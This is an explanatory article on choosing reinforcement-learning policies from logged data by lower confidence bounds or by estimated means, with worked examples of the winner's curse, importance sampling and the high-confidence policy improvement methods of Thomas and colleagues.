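# Choosing policies by a lower bound or by mean performance under safety constraints

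## Why the highest estimate and the highest lower bound can pick different policies

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A retailer's policy might give the probability of showing each offer to each visitor, and a hospital's might map a patient's readings to a dose. Organisations often have to choose a new policy from limited data while a tolerable one is already in use, and a bad choice can do harm before anyone notices. They can choose the policy with the highest estimated average performance. A more cautious method is to choose the policy with the highest lower bound, which is the level of performance that the data support with high probability. This method may reject the policy with the highest estimate if that estimate is based on too little data.

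### Values, estimates and bounds

The *value* of a policy π, written V(π), is its true expected performance. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes systems built at Adobe in which a policy earns a reward of 1 whenever a user accepts a recommendation, so its value is the expected total of acceptances per user, with later ones discounted. Because the value can't be observed directly, an analyst computes an estimate, V̂(π), from data generated by some *behaviour policy*. The *baseline policy* is the one already in use or known to be acceptable. It is often, but not always, the behaviour policy.

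A second dataset, collected in the same way, would give a somewhat different estimate. The *standard error*, s(π), is the standard deviation of the estimate across such repeated datasets. For an average of n independent observations, it equals the standard deviation of one observation divided by √n, so halving it takes four times the data. It also depends on *coverage*, which is how well the data represent the actions the policy would take. A policy close to the behaviour policy usually has a small standard error, while one that favours rarely tried actions usually has a large one.

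A one-sided lower confidence bound falls at or below the true value in at least a fraction 1 − δ of datasets, where δ is an error probability the analyst chooses, say 0.05. If the errors are roughly normal, the bound is V̂(π) − z·s(π), where V̂(π) is the estimate, s(π) is its standard error, and z = 1.645 for δ = 0.05. Theocharous and colleagues replace z with a quantile of Student's t distribution, which is a little larger when the sample is small. Brunskill (2020), in *Lecture 14* of a Stanford course, applies Hoeffding's inequality to the same problem. The inequality doesn't require normal errors. For n independent observations between 0 and b, it gives a bound of the sample mean minus b·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). This bound is usually lower because the formula uses only the range of the observations, not how much they vary within it.

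The 95% in a 95% lower bound describes how reliably the procedure produces correct bounds, but it is often misread. In the doctoral thesis *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) imagines a researcher who computes a 95% lower bound of 0.8 on a new policy's performance. It would be wrong to report that the policy's performance is at least 0.8 with probability 95%, because the performance and the computed bound are both fixed numbers, so the performance either is at least 0.8 or is not. Assigning a probability to the performance requires a prior, a distribution that describes which values were plausible before the data came in.

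### The two objectives on one example

The *mean objective* selects the policy that maximises

V̂(π).

The *lower-bound objective*, also called pessimistic, selects the policy that maximises

V̂(π) − c·s(π).

Setting c = 0 recovers the mean objective, and c = 1.645 gives the 95% bound under normal errors. Values in between give intermediate degrees of caution. *Pessimistic Model Selection for Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this form to choose among trained policies, with a normal quantile as c. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) give their own algorithms a similar parameter, which ranges from taking the data at face value to full pessimism. They remark that the best setting generally lies between these extremes.

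Take a baseline worth exactly 0.60 and two candidates. Policy A has an estimate of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.10, and policy B an estimate of 0.66 with a standard error of 0.02. If each trial is a plain success or failure, those standard errors correspond to about 21 trials of A and about 560 of B. The 95% bounds are:

- A: 0.70 − 1.645 × 0.10 ≈ 0.54
- B: 0.66 − 1.645 × 0.02 ≈ 0.63

Policy A has the higher mean, but policy B has the higher lower bound when c is above 0.5. At c = 0.5, A's bound of 0.70 − 0.10c equals B's bound of 0.66 − 0.02c. This corresponds to a one-sided confidence level of only 69%.

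If errors are normal and the prior is flat (every value equally plausible beforehand), A's true value has a normal distribution with mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.10. The baseline is one standard deviation below that mean, so A has about a 16% chance of being worse than the baseline. The baseline is three standard deviations below B's mean, so B's chance of being worse is about 0.1%. But A has the higher expected value and about a 65% chance of being better than B.

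Someone who faces a hundred separate choices like this one, and cares only about the total, should therefore take A every time. The average gain over the baseline is 0.10 instead of 0.06, although about sixteen of the choices will do worse than the baseline. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) favors greedy selection, which maximizes the estimated mean, because it judges policies by average performance across many problems. Someone who chooses only once, or who must answer for every deterioration, has a reason to take B.

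A's higher expected value depends on the flat prior, though. Suppose experience suggests that new candidates cluster around the baseline, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Bayes' rule then shrinks both estimates towards 0.60, and shrinks A's more because it is noisier. A keeps 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.10²) = 20% of its apparent lead over the baseline and ends at 0.62. B keeps 86% of its lead and ends at about 0.65. B now has the higher expected value, even though the calculation gives no extra weight to avoiding harm. Some of the apparent caution in the lower-bound objective is therefore just sensible averaging with prior knowledge. A stays ahead only if the prior's standard deviation exceeds about 0.12.

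### The winner's curse

Selecting the policy with the highest estimate adds another error, because that policy probably ranks first partly by luck. Its estimate is therefore too high on average, even if every estimate was unbiased before the comparison. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*; economists and statisticians also call it the winner's curse. With three alternatives of equal true value and normal errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average.

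The excess shrinks if one alternative really is better, but more slowly than the original article reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error and gives an expected disappointment of 0.54, not 0.22, when the true values are one unit apart. The choice is correct 73% of the time in that case, so one can pick the right option and still substantially overestimate its value.

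The problem grows with the number of candidates, and it becomes a safety problem when the analyst compares the winner with a baseline. Suppose twenty policies each have a true value of 0.58, slightly below the baseline of 0.60, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard error of 0.05. The highest of twenty normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate averages about 0.67. The chosen policy therefore appears to improve on the baseline by about 0.07 on average, although it is actually 0.02 worse.

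One rule is to deploy the policy with the highest estimate if that estimate exceeds 0.60. Each policy's estimate exceeds 0.60 if its error is greater than 0.02, or 0.4 standard errors, which happens with probability 0.345. The rule avoids deploying a worse policy only if all twenty estimates fall short, which has probability 0.655²⁰, or about 0.0002. It therefore deploys a worse policy 99.98% of the time.

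Separate 95% bounds help less than one might expect. A policy passes if its estimate minus 1.645 × 0.05 exceeds 0.60, so the estimate must reach 0.682. This requires an overestimate of 2.04 standard errors, which has a probability of 0.0204 for each policy. The chance that at least one of twenty passes is 1 − 0.9796²⁰, or about 34%. If all twenty were worth exactly 0.60, the minimum acceptable value, the chance would be about 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

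A guarantee for one test does not carry over to the best of many, which is known as the *multiple-comparisons problem*. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) explain that testing two policies on the same data, each with error probability δ, and deploying whichever passes can produce an error rate as high as 2δ. For k policies the ceiling is kδ, by Boole's inequality (the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities). The usual correction is to give each policy an error probability of δ/k. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) mentions the same correction, which it calls a union bound, for a policy chosen from a finite set by its lower bound.

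With δ/k = 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.807. To pass, an estimate must reach 0.60 + 2.807 × 0.05 = 0.740, which requires an error of 3.2 standard errors. Each policy passes with probability 0.00067, and the probability that at least one of the twenty passes is about 1.3%.

| Rule | Estimate needed | Chance that one policy worth 0.58 passes | Chance that any of twenty passes | Chance that a policy worth 0.66 passes |
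|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate above baseline | 0.600 | 34.5% | 99.98% | 88% |
| Separate 95% bounds | 0.682 | 2.0% | 34% | 33% |
| Bounds corrected for 20 comparisons | 0.740 | 0.07% | 1.3% | 5% |

The last column shows how often a policy truly worth 0.66, a real improvement, passes each bound. It passes a separate bound a third of the time and the corrected one about one time in twenty. To give it an even chance of passing the corrected bound, the analyst would need about five and a half times as much data. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes a related problem in randomised experiments, where the common methods of removing the winner's curse from an estimate also increase its variance, sometimes so much that the experimenter can no longer tell whether the winner is worth deploying.

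Boole's inequality holds even when the tests are dependent, as tests on shared data usually are. The formula 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ relies on independence here. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrects a ceiling of 2δ to kδ for k successive tests, and notes that the tighter formula remains unproven there because the tests share training data. If the estimates rise and fall together, dividing δ by k is stricter than necessary. An analyst can instead hold back part of the data to test a single chosen policy, or use a bootstrap (repeated resampling of the data) to build a *simultaneous bound*, a set of bounds that all hold at once with probability 1 − δ.

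Choosing by a lower bound does not remove bias from the estimates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) considers evaluations that rely on a predictive model of outcomes. If the model is biased, the bias remains even when separate samples are used to choose the policy and to evaluate it. A standard error measures only scatter, so a bound that relies on it alone does not correct for this bias.

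### Where the objective matters and where only the threshold does

In the example of the twenty policies, ranking by the lower bound gives the same order as ranking by the estimate, because the standard errors are equal and the bound subtracts the same amount from every estimate. Buckman and colleagues make the general point that penalising all policies equally changes no decision. All the protection in the table comes from comparing the bound with 0.60.

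The two criteria can pick different policies when some estimates are more uncertain than others. Buckman and colleagues construct a problem with 1,000 actions, each giving a reward of 0 or 1. The first action has a 99% chance of giving 1, and the data contain 10,000 trials of it. Each of the other 999 has a 1% chance, and the data contain one trial of each. At least one of those single trials almost certainly gave 1 (the chance that none did is about 4 in 100,000), so a terrible action has a perfect average. The first action's average is almost certainly below 1, so picking the action with the highest average nearly always means picking a terrible one.

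Hoeffding bounds, corrected for 1,000 comparisons at δ = 0.05, reverse the choice. The first action's lower bound is about 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97. An action with only one trial, which happened to pay 1, has a lower bound of 1 − 2.2 = −1.2, which is uninformative because no payoff can fall below 0.

The example is extreme, as its inventors concede, but the asymmetry behind it is general. One large overestimate among the candidates can lead to a bad choice, while underestimates do limited harm as long as one good policy is not underestimated. This is why a score that errs low where data are scarce is appealing.

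Ranking policies by lower bound can be too cautious. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) compared ways of ranking policies on a range of simulated tasks and found that ranking by lower bound did not always lead to lower regret, the shortfall from the best available policy. One would expect this when the data cover the best policy poorly.

### Objective, constraint and safety test

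People say that a method "uses a lower bound" for three quite different procedures. A third candidate separates them. Add policy C, with an estimate of 0.68 and a standard error of 0.04, so that its 95% bound is 0.68 − 1.645 × 0.04 ≈ 0.61. (The bounds here are separate ones, to keep the numbers familiar.)

When the bound is the *objective*, the analyst picks the policy with the highest bound, which is B at 0.63. This procedure always returns a policy, even if every bound is below the baseline.

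With the bound as a *constraint on a mean objective*, the analyst discards every policy whose bound is below 0.60 and chooses the one with the highest estimate from the rest. This excludes A and leaves B and C, of which C has the higher estimate, 0.68. The bound only determines which policies are admissible, so exceeding 0.60 by a wide margin does not improve a policy's ranking.

When the bound is used as a *final safety test*, the analyst selects a policy by any method and then checks whether its bound reaches the required level. If it does not, the baseline stays in place as the *fallback*. If the analyst used the mean objective to select the candidate, the candidate would be A. Its bound of 0.54 would fail the test, so the baseline would stay in place even though B and C would both have passed.

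Thomas and colleagues avoid that waste by combining all three procedures. Their search picks the policy with the highest estimated value among those they predict will pass the later test. If it finds none, it picks the policy with the highest predicted lower bound. A final test on separate data then returns either the chosen policy or "No Solution Found". The separate data are essential, because when Thomas tried the simpler scheme of maximising the bound and testing the winner on the same data, the error rates in preliminary experiments were far too high.

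The guarantee limits to δ the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below the required level. It does not mean that a returned policy is good with probability 1 − δ. Thomas illustrates this with an algorithm that returns "No Solution Found" with probability 1 − δ and a bad policy the rest of the time. This algorithm meets the definition of safety even though every policy it returns is bad. The same problem occurs with the twenty policies worth 0.58. Under the corrected bounds, at least one passes in only 1.3% of repetitions, but any policy that passes is worse than the baseline. An algorithm that never changes anything is also safe in this sense, so a low violation rate means little without the gain over the baseline and the frequency of the fallback.

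### A bound on the mean is not a bound on outcomes

Choosing a policy by its lower bound is a way to be cautious when its average performance is uncertain. This differs from disliking variable outcomes, but the two are easy to confuse because people describe both in terms of "the worst case".

Suppose a policy succeeds 66% of the time, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. After 100 trials with 66 successes, the standard error is 0.047 and the 95% lower bound on the mean is 0.58. After 10,000 trials at the same success rate, the bound is 0.65, and it approaches 0.66 with more data. The fifth percentile of individual outcomes stays at 0 however much data we collect, because 34% of cases fail. A tighter bound on the mean doesn't reduce a patient's risk of being one of those failures.

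Suppose a second policy yields 0.62 every time. With 10,000 trials, the lower-bound objective picks the first, more variable policy, by 0.65 to 0.62. With 100 trials it picks the steady one, but only because variable outcomes make an average harder to measure. This preference disappears as data accumulate, whereas a risk-averse chooser might keep it forever. Thomas and colleagues define safety by expected return, and Brunskill lists performance on a single trajectory (one complete run of decisions and rewards) as a separate question.

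Experimenters sometimes also report *CVaR (conditional value at risk) over runs*. They repeat training, each time on a fresh dataset, and average the results of the worst 10% of runs, or some other stated percentage. This measures how badly a selection method does when its data is unlucky. A method can do well on this measure and still choose policies whose individual outcomes vary widely.

The word "violation" has two meanings. In much of this literature, it means that the selected policy's value is below the baseline's. Brunskill states the corresponding requirement as the new policy's value being at least the baseline's, or some fixed minimum, with probability at least 1 − δ. Elsewhere, a violation means that an outcome measured separately from performance, such as the rate of serious side effects, exceeds a limit. The analyst then needs an upper bound on that outcome to have high confidence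 that it stays under the limit. A policy that raises the success rate from 0.60 to 0.66 but also raises the rate of serious harm from 1% to 3% would meet the baseline requirement but violate a 2% limit on serious harm.

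## High-confidence policy improvement from logged trajectories

Thomas and colleagues' procedure uses a lower bound as a constraint and again as a final test, and it needs this bound for a policy that nobody has run yet. The available data are trajectories from the old policy, which record the state, action and reward at each step. Thomas calls bounding a new policy's value from such data *high-confidence off-policy evaluation*, where "off-policy" means that a different policy generated the data.

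### Estimating one policy from another policy's data

Each trajectory τ has a *return* R(τ), the total of its rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V(π) is the expected return under π. Write p(τ) for the probability of a trajectory under the new policy π, and q(τ) for its probability under the behaviour policy β. As long as q(τ) is above zero wherever p(τ) is,

V(π) = Σ p(τ) · R(τ) = Σ q(τ) · [p(τ)/q(τ)] · R(τ).

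The last sum is an average over trajectories generated by β, like those in the log. So we can get an unbiased estimate of V(π) by multiplying each logged return by p(τ)/q(τ) and averaging the results, which is called *importance sampling*. For example, a trajectory that π would produce twice as often as β gets a weight of 2.

The ratio looks impossible to compute, because both probabilities depend on how the environment responds to each action. But the environment responds in the same way whichever policy is acting, so its probabilities appear in both p(τ) and q(τ) and cancel. Only the action probabilities remain:

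X = R(τ) · [π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁)] · … · [π(a_T|s_T)/β(a_T|s_T)].

X is the *importance-weighted return*, and the product of the ratios is the *importance weight*. The analyst doesn't need a model of the environment, but must know the probability with which β chose each logged action.

Sometimes π takes an action that β never takes, so the log contains nothing about its consequences. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in a companion paper, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that the expected value of X is then at most V(π), because returns are never negative. A lower bound on that expected value is therefore also a valid lower bound on V(π), though perhaps a very loose one.

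### Why long trajectories are a problem

Suppose β chooses between actions a and b by a fair coin flip at each step, while π chooses a 90% of the time. Let the return be the share of steps on which the action was a, so that V(π) = 0.9 however long the trajectory is. Each a multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each b multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With two steps, the possibilities are:

| Actions | Probability under β | Weight | Return | Weighted return |
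|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0.25 | 3.24 | 1 | 3.24 |
| a, b or b, a | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| b, b | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.25 × 3.24 + 0.50 × 0.18 = 0.9, which is correct, but no single trajectory gives a value close to it. The variance of the weighted return is 1.83. If π had generated the trajectories, the variance of the return would be only 0.045.

The variance grows with the horizon because the weights multiply. The average squared ratio at one step is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64. After two steps the average squared weight is 1.64² = 2.69, and after T steps it is 1.64ᵀ. The two policies differ by the same moderate amount at every step, but the data requirement grows exponentially:

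| Steps | Variance of X | Trajectories for a standard error of 0.05 | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 324 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 732 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 137 | 55,000 | 357 |
| 20 | 19,300 | 7.7 million | 127,000 |

With twenty steps, the largest weight arises about once in a million trajectories. A log of 10,000 trajectories probably contains no trajectory with that weight and gives too low an estimate. If it does contain one, that one trajectory adds almost 13 to an estimate that should be 0.9. The estimate therefore has a heavy upper tail: it is usually a little or a lot too low, and occasionally much too high.

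Thomas shows the same pattern in a gridworld, a simulated grid on which an agent moves from square to square. He evaluated a better policy using 500,000 trajectories, each up to 100 steps long, from a policy that moved at random. The mean of the weighted returns matched the true value of 0.900 to three decimal places. But about 71% of the weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68. The theoretical maximum was around 10⁶⁰, the most extreme ratio of the policies' action probabilities raised to the 100th power.

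That theoretical maximum makes the Hoeffding bound far too loose, because the bound subtracts an amount proportional to the range of possible values. Thomas and colleagues tested it on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car must reverse up one hill to gain the speed to climb another. Their 100,000 trajectories had a mean weighted return of 0.191. The largest observed value was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion. Although the quantity being estimated can't be below zero, Hoeffding's inequality gave it a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000.

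Some estimators have less variance. *Per-decision* importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that reward, and doubly robust estimation (covered in the next section) adds a model of the environment. On the gridworld data, per-decision estimates from single trajectories ranged only from 0.8 to 1.6. However, rewards there can be negative, so the smallest possible estimate was about −10⁵⁸, too low for a useful exact lower bound. Thomas therefore shifts the rewards so that none are negative, which brings back most of the upper tail of the estimates' distribution.

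### Three lower bounds

Thomas and colleagues give three ways to turn n weighted returns into a lower bound. The first makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. It works as follows:

1. Choose a cap c and replace each weighted return Xᵢ by Yᵢ, the smaller of Xᵢ and c. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the Yᵢ is also a lower bound on V(π).
2. Apply the empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil to the Yᵢ. This inequality uses the sample variance as well as the range, and the range is now only c.

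With Ȳ as the mean of the capped values and s as their standard deviation, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π) ≥ Ȳ − 7c·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) − s·√(2·ln(2/δ)/n).

A large cap makes the second term large, and a small cap pulls down Ȳ. The best cap lies in between, but the analyst can't choose it from the data used to compute the bound, because the proof requires a fixed cap c. Thomas and colleagues use a random twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. On the Mountain Car data, the best cap was around 100, and the bound was 0.154, not far below the sample mean of 0.191. The same inequality with the cap at the theoretical maximum gave −129,703. Anderson's inequality, which is older and uses the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one, gave 0.055.

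The capped bound requires only that the trajectories are independent and the environment stays the same. It also works when several behaviour policies generated the data. Thomas compares it with an independent proposal by Bottou and colleagues, who set any weight at or above the fifth largest to zero. That threshold comes from the same data as the bound, so their guarantee is only approximate. Their method gave looser bounds than the capped method in every gridworld comparison, even though an approximate method should give tighter ones.

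The second bound comes from Student's t-test. The analyst takes the mean of the weighted returns and subtracts the standard error times a t quantile, as in the recommendation systems of the previous section. This assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. The central limit theorem makes this assumption reasonable for large n, but n may need to be very large if the weighted returns have a heavy tail.

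In this setting, the t-test's lower bound usually errs on the cautious side. If one weighted return x is far larger than all the others, it adds x/n to the mean but also makes the standard error roughly x/n. Since the bound subtracts at least 1.645 standard errors, an unusually good trajectory can lower the bound. This is only a tendency, and for some distributions the t-test's error rate exceeds δ.

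The third bound uses the *bootstrap* to estimate how the sample mean varies. The computer draws n values from the sample with replacement, records their mean, and repeats this 2,000 times. A simple 95% lower bound would be the 5th percentile of these 2,000 means. The *bias-corrected and accelerated* version, BCa for short, moves to a different percentile using two numbers:

- z₀ measures bias. It is the normal quantile of the share of resampled means that fall below the original mean, so it is zero when exactly half do.
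- a measures skew. The analyst computes it by leaving out one observation at a time and recording how the mean changes.

The bound is then the percentile Φ(z₀ − (z − z₀)/(1 + a(z − z₀))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z = 1.645 for a 95% bound. If the corrections z₀ and a are both zero, this is the 5th percentile. If both are 0.05, it is about the 7.7th, so the bound is higher. Data with a long upper tail usually give positive corrections, which is how BCa avoids much of the t-test's excess caution. BCa assumes that the resampled means vary around the sample mean as the means of real repeated samples would vary around the true mean. Thomas and colleagues defend it by pointing out that medical researchers commonly rely on it.

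They checked all three bounds on a skewed distribution, a gamma with shape 2 and scale 50. For each sample size from 20 to 2,000, they ran 100,000 trials, computed a 95% lower bound in each, and counted an error if the bound exceeded the true mean of 100. The capped inequality produced no errors. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. BCa's error rate stayed at about 5% throughout. When Thomas reran the check with a million trials and samples as small as five, BCa's error rate was slightly above 5% for most sample sizes.

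The check provides only limited reassurance about BCa. Thomas and colleagues describe this gamma distribution as having a heavy tail similar to that of weighted returns, but its standard deviation is only 0.7 times its mean, compared with 13 times in the ten-step example above.

### How the algorithm selects a policy

The user sets an error probability δ and a required performance level, written here as V₀. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues then puts one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set. It uses the training set to choose a single candidate policy, which it tests once on the test set.

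The search has to anticipate the test. For each policy it considers, the algorithm predicts the lower bound that the test set will give, by combining the mean and spread in the training set with the size of the test set. Because the test set is four times as large, the predicted standard error is half the one in the training set. Each policy then gets a score:

- its estimated mean V̂(π), if its predicted lower bound is at least V₀;
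- its predicted lower bound, if that bound is below V₀.

The candidate is the policy with the highest score. In the previous section, policy A had an estimate of 0.70 and a bound of 0.54, B had 0.66 and 0.63, and C had 0.68 and 0.61. Here we treat those bounds as predictions. With V₀ = 0.60, the bounds for B and C reach the required level, so their scores are their estimates, 0.66 and 0.68. A's score is its bound, 0.54, so C becomes the candidate. With V₀ = 0.65, no bound reaches the required level, so each policy's score is its bound and B becomes the candidate.

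A policy's estimated mean is normally above its bound, so policies predicted to pass the test score above V₀ and outrank those predicted to fail, which score below it. Among the policies predicted to pass, only the estimated mean matters, so the method maximises the mean subject to a constraint on the bound. If no policy looks safe, it maximises the bound instead, to find the candidate with the best chance of passing the test.

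Thomas and colleagues compute V̂(π) with *weighted importance sampling*, which divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This estimate always lies between 0 and 1 and varies much less, but it is biased. The bias can lead to a poor candidate, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the test of the candidate uses only the lower bound.

The final step computes the actual bound from the test set and keeps the old policy unless that bound reaches V₀. Because this is a single test on separate data, the chance of returning a policy worth less than V₀ is at most δ. Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm *safe* when it uses the capped inequality, which makes this guarantee exact, and *semi-safe* when it uses the t-test or BCa, which make it approximate.

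Even the exact version's guarantee assumes that V₀ is known, but in the experiments V₀ is an estimate of the initial policy's performance. If that estimate is 0.01 too low, the algorithm may accept a policy that is almost 0.01 worse than the initial one without breaking its guarantee.

The one-fifth share is a rule of thumb, which gives most of the data to the test. Its drawback is that a search over many policies in a small training set tends to overfit. It finds a policy that appears excellent and certain to pass, and that policy then fails the test. To limit this, Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures of the initial policy π₀ and some other policy π:

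(mixture's probability of a) = α·π(a|s) + (1 − α)·π₀(a|s).

If α = 0.5 and the initial policy chooses an action 40% of the time, the mixture must choose it between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm picks α by cross-validation within the training set. It repeatedly searches for a policy on most of the training data and scores the result on the rest, then keeps the α with the best average score.

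Mixing also reduces the largest possible weights. If the initial policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, an unrestricted new policy can double the weight at every step, for a maximum of 1,024 after ten steps. With α = 0.5, the weight grows by a factor of at most 1.5 per step, for a maximum of about 58. Mixing limits how much the new policy can improve, but it allows a bound that the available data can support.

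### Daedalus: repeating the improvement

Thomas and colleagues also describe an incremental version, Daedalus. It keeps a list of policies that have passed the test, starting with only the initial policy. In each round it runs the policy on the list with the highest estimated mean, adds a fifth of the new trajectories to the training set and the rest to the test set, and looks for a new candidate. A candidate joins the list if it passes the test and has a higher estimated mean than every policy already on it. Daedalus then empties the test set.

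The error probability is δ in each round and at most kδ over k rounds, as Thomas states in his thesis. The Mountain Car experiment collected 50 trajectories per round, so the 900 trajectories that Thomas and colleagues plot correspond to 18 rounds. Over the whole run, the method therefore guarantees only that the probability of ever accepting a bad policy is at most 90%. The required performance in these experiments also stays at the initial policy's level, so a later policy can be worse than the one it replaces and still meet the guarantee.

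Emptying the test set after each success discards most of the data. A variant called Daedalus2 keeps the data, so the test set grows with every round. Later candidates then depend indirectly on the data used to test them. The first test set helps determine whether the first candidate passes, and therefore which policy generates the next batch of data. That batch influences the second candidate, which the algorithm then tests partly on the first test set.

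Thomas and colleagues argue that this influence is slight, because it passes mainly through a single yes-or-no result, and that the capped inequality has far more slack than it needs to absorb it. The argument is plausible but not a proof. Formally, Daedalus2 with the capped inequality keeps its guarantee only until the policy first changes. All the published results for repeated improvement come from Daedalus2, not from the version with the guarantee.

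### The experiments

Thomas and colleagues used three simulated tasks, with δ = 0.05 throughout. The first was a 4 × 4 gridworld in which the agent loses a point for every move until it reaches the opposite corner, and each run lasts at most ten moves. The second was Mountain Car. The third was a digital marketing problem in which the policy chooses between groups of advertisements for each visitor and earns a reward for a click. Thomas and colleagues simulated the visitors using data from a Fortune 20 company's website.

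The bounds differ most clearly in a single policy improvement on Mountain Car, which Thomas and colleagues tested with 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 trajectories, repeating each test 100 times. The capped inequality never changed the policy with 50 trajectories but produced improvements with 900, and cross-validation reduced this requirement to 400. The t-test needed less data than the inequality, and BCa needed the least. All three methods found an optimal policy with 5,000 trajectories, so a loose bound delayed improvement but didn't lower final performance.

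With Daedalus2, BCa could certify improvements from as few as 50 trajectories. Repeated small improvements also made better use of the data than one large one. After 200 trajectories in Mountain Car, a single improvement with the t-test or BCa gave an average normalised return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Each improved policy generates data more like the data that the good policies in the next round would generate, so the importance weights are less extreme and the bounds are tighter.

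Thomas later reran the experiments with improved estimators and found much the same ordering. In the gridworld, where the initial policy had a normalised return of 0.22, BCa with cross-validation was the only method to change the policy after 50 trajectories. After 700 trajectories, all the methods had improved it. Cross-validation helped the capped inequality a lot but slightly reduced BCa's performance at 700 trajectories, probably because it kept policies too close to the initial one when overfitting was no longer a problem.

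The algorithms rarely accepted a bad policy. With the allowed error rate set at 5%, Thomas and colleagues report no errors in the gridworld or the marketing task, and error rates below 0.6% in Mountain Car for every combination of bound and search method.

The marketing error rates are weaker evidence than the others because the curves average only ten trials. A method with a true error rate of 5% per trial would get through ten trials without an error 60% of the time. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports how often a policy chosen by its estimated mean, with no test, would have been worse than the initial one. The experiments therefore show that selection with a bound was safe on these tasks, but not how much of that safety came from the bound. A later section describes a 2019 gridworld benchmark that compares this method with others that have no such test.

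### What the unused error allowance costs

An error rate below 0.6% when 5% is allowed suggests that the test is too strict, but the quality of the candidates also affects the rate. The algorithm can make an error only if its candidate is truly worse than V₀, so a search that mostly finds good candidates will have few errors even with a lenient test.

Thomas's evaluation experiments separate the two effects because they fix the new policy in advance and count an error whenever the bound exceeds that policy's true value. The t-test and BCa had error rates of about 5%, while the exact methods, including the capped inequality, had rates near zero. So BCa's low error rate in policy improvement probably reflects good candidate policies, while the capped inequality is stricter than the user asked for.

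For δ = 0.05, the last term of the formula subtracts √(2·ln 40) = 2.72 standard errors, while a normal approximation would subtract 1.645. If the errors are roughly normal, 2.72 standard errors correspond to an error probability of 0.3%, so an analyst who asks for 95% confidence gets about 99.7%. The larger multiplier alone increases the required data by a factor of 2.7, and the term with the cap increases it further. If the capped returns have a standard deviation of 1, the cap is 10, and the estimated mean is 0.1 above the required level, certifying the policy takes about 2,100 trajectories with the inequality and about 270 with the normal approximation.

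While these extra trajectories accumulate, the inferior initial policy stays in use. In the marketing evaluation by Thomas and colleagues, the new policy averaged 0.086 clicks per visitor, about 12% more than the old policy's 0.0765. The capped inequality needed 2 million simulated trajectories to confirm with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, and its lower bound was then 0.077. With 5 million, the bound was 0.0803. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so collecting this much data was feasible, but few hospitals could collect that many patient records.

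Thomas's later version did better on a different company's data, with trajectories of 10 steps instead of 20 and an improved estimator. With 100,000 trajectories, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447%. The old policy's rate was 0.432%, and the new policy's true rate was 0.496%. The lower bound was therefore about 3% above the old policy's rate, while the true improvement was about 15%.

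Still, Daedalus needed far less data than conservative policy iteration, a 2002 algorithm that also has a high-probability guarantee. In the 2015 gridworld, conservative policy iteration would have needed more than 1,400 trajectories, the most shown on the plot, to make a single change. However, if the current policy is far enough from optimal, conservative policy iteration is guaranteed with high probability to replace it with a better one, while Daedalus may keep the initial policy indefinitely.

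BCa recovers most of the lost data, but Thomas's preferred version combines it with a form of weighted importance sampling that is biased when there are few trajectories. With a single trajectory, this estimator returns roughly the behaviour policy's performance because the weights in the numerator and denominator cancel, and it moves towards the new policy's value only as data accumulate. In the gridworld, the bounds were too high far more than 5% of the time when the new policy was worse than the behaviour policy and there were few trajectories.

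Thomas considers this tolerable because the inflated bounds were still mostly below the behaviour policy's value, so they would seldom make the new policy look like an improvement. That defence works when the required level is the behaviour policy's performance, but not when it is some lower minimum. Suppose the behaviour policy is worth 0.80, the minimum is 0.60 and the new policy is worth 0.50. A bound of 0.70 is below the behaviour policy's value but still passes a new policy that should fail.

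### When the environment changes

All three bounds assume that the probabilities of the environment's starting conditions, responses to actions and rewards stay the same for every trajectory, both in the log and after deployment. Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantees are otherwise only approximate, and mention that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day because visitors' behaviour drifts.

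More data from the past doesn't solve this. Suppose a new policy's lower bound is 0.63 against a required level of 0.60, and a change in the environment then lowers its value by 0.05. The bound was correct for the period of the log, but the policy is now probably worth less than the required level. The error probability δ accounts only for sampling error, so lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 doesn't reliably protect against such a change. It may even increase the risk, because a stricter bound needs more trajectories, which take longer to collect, and the oldest ones then describe conditions that may no longer exist.

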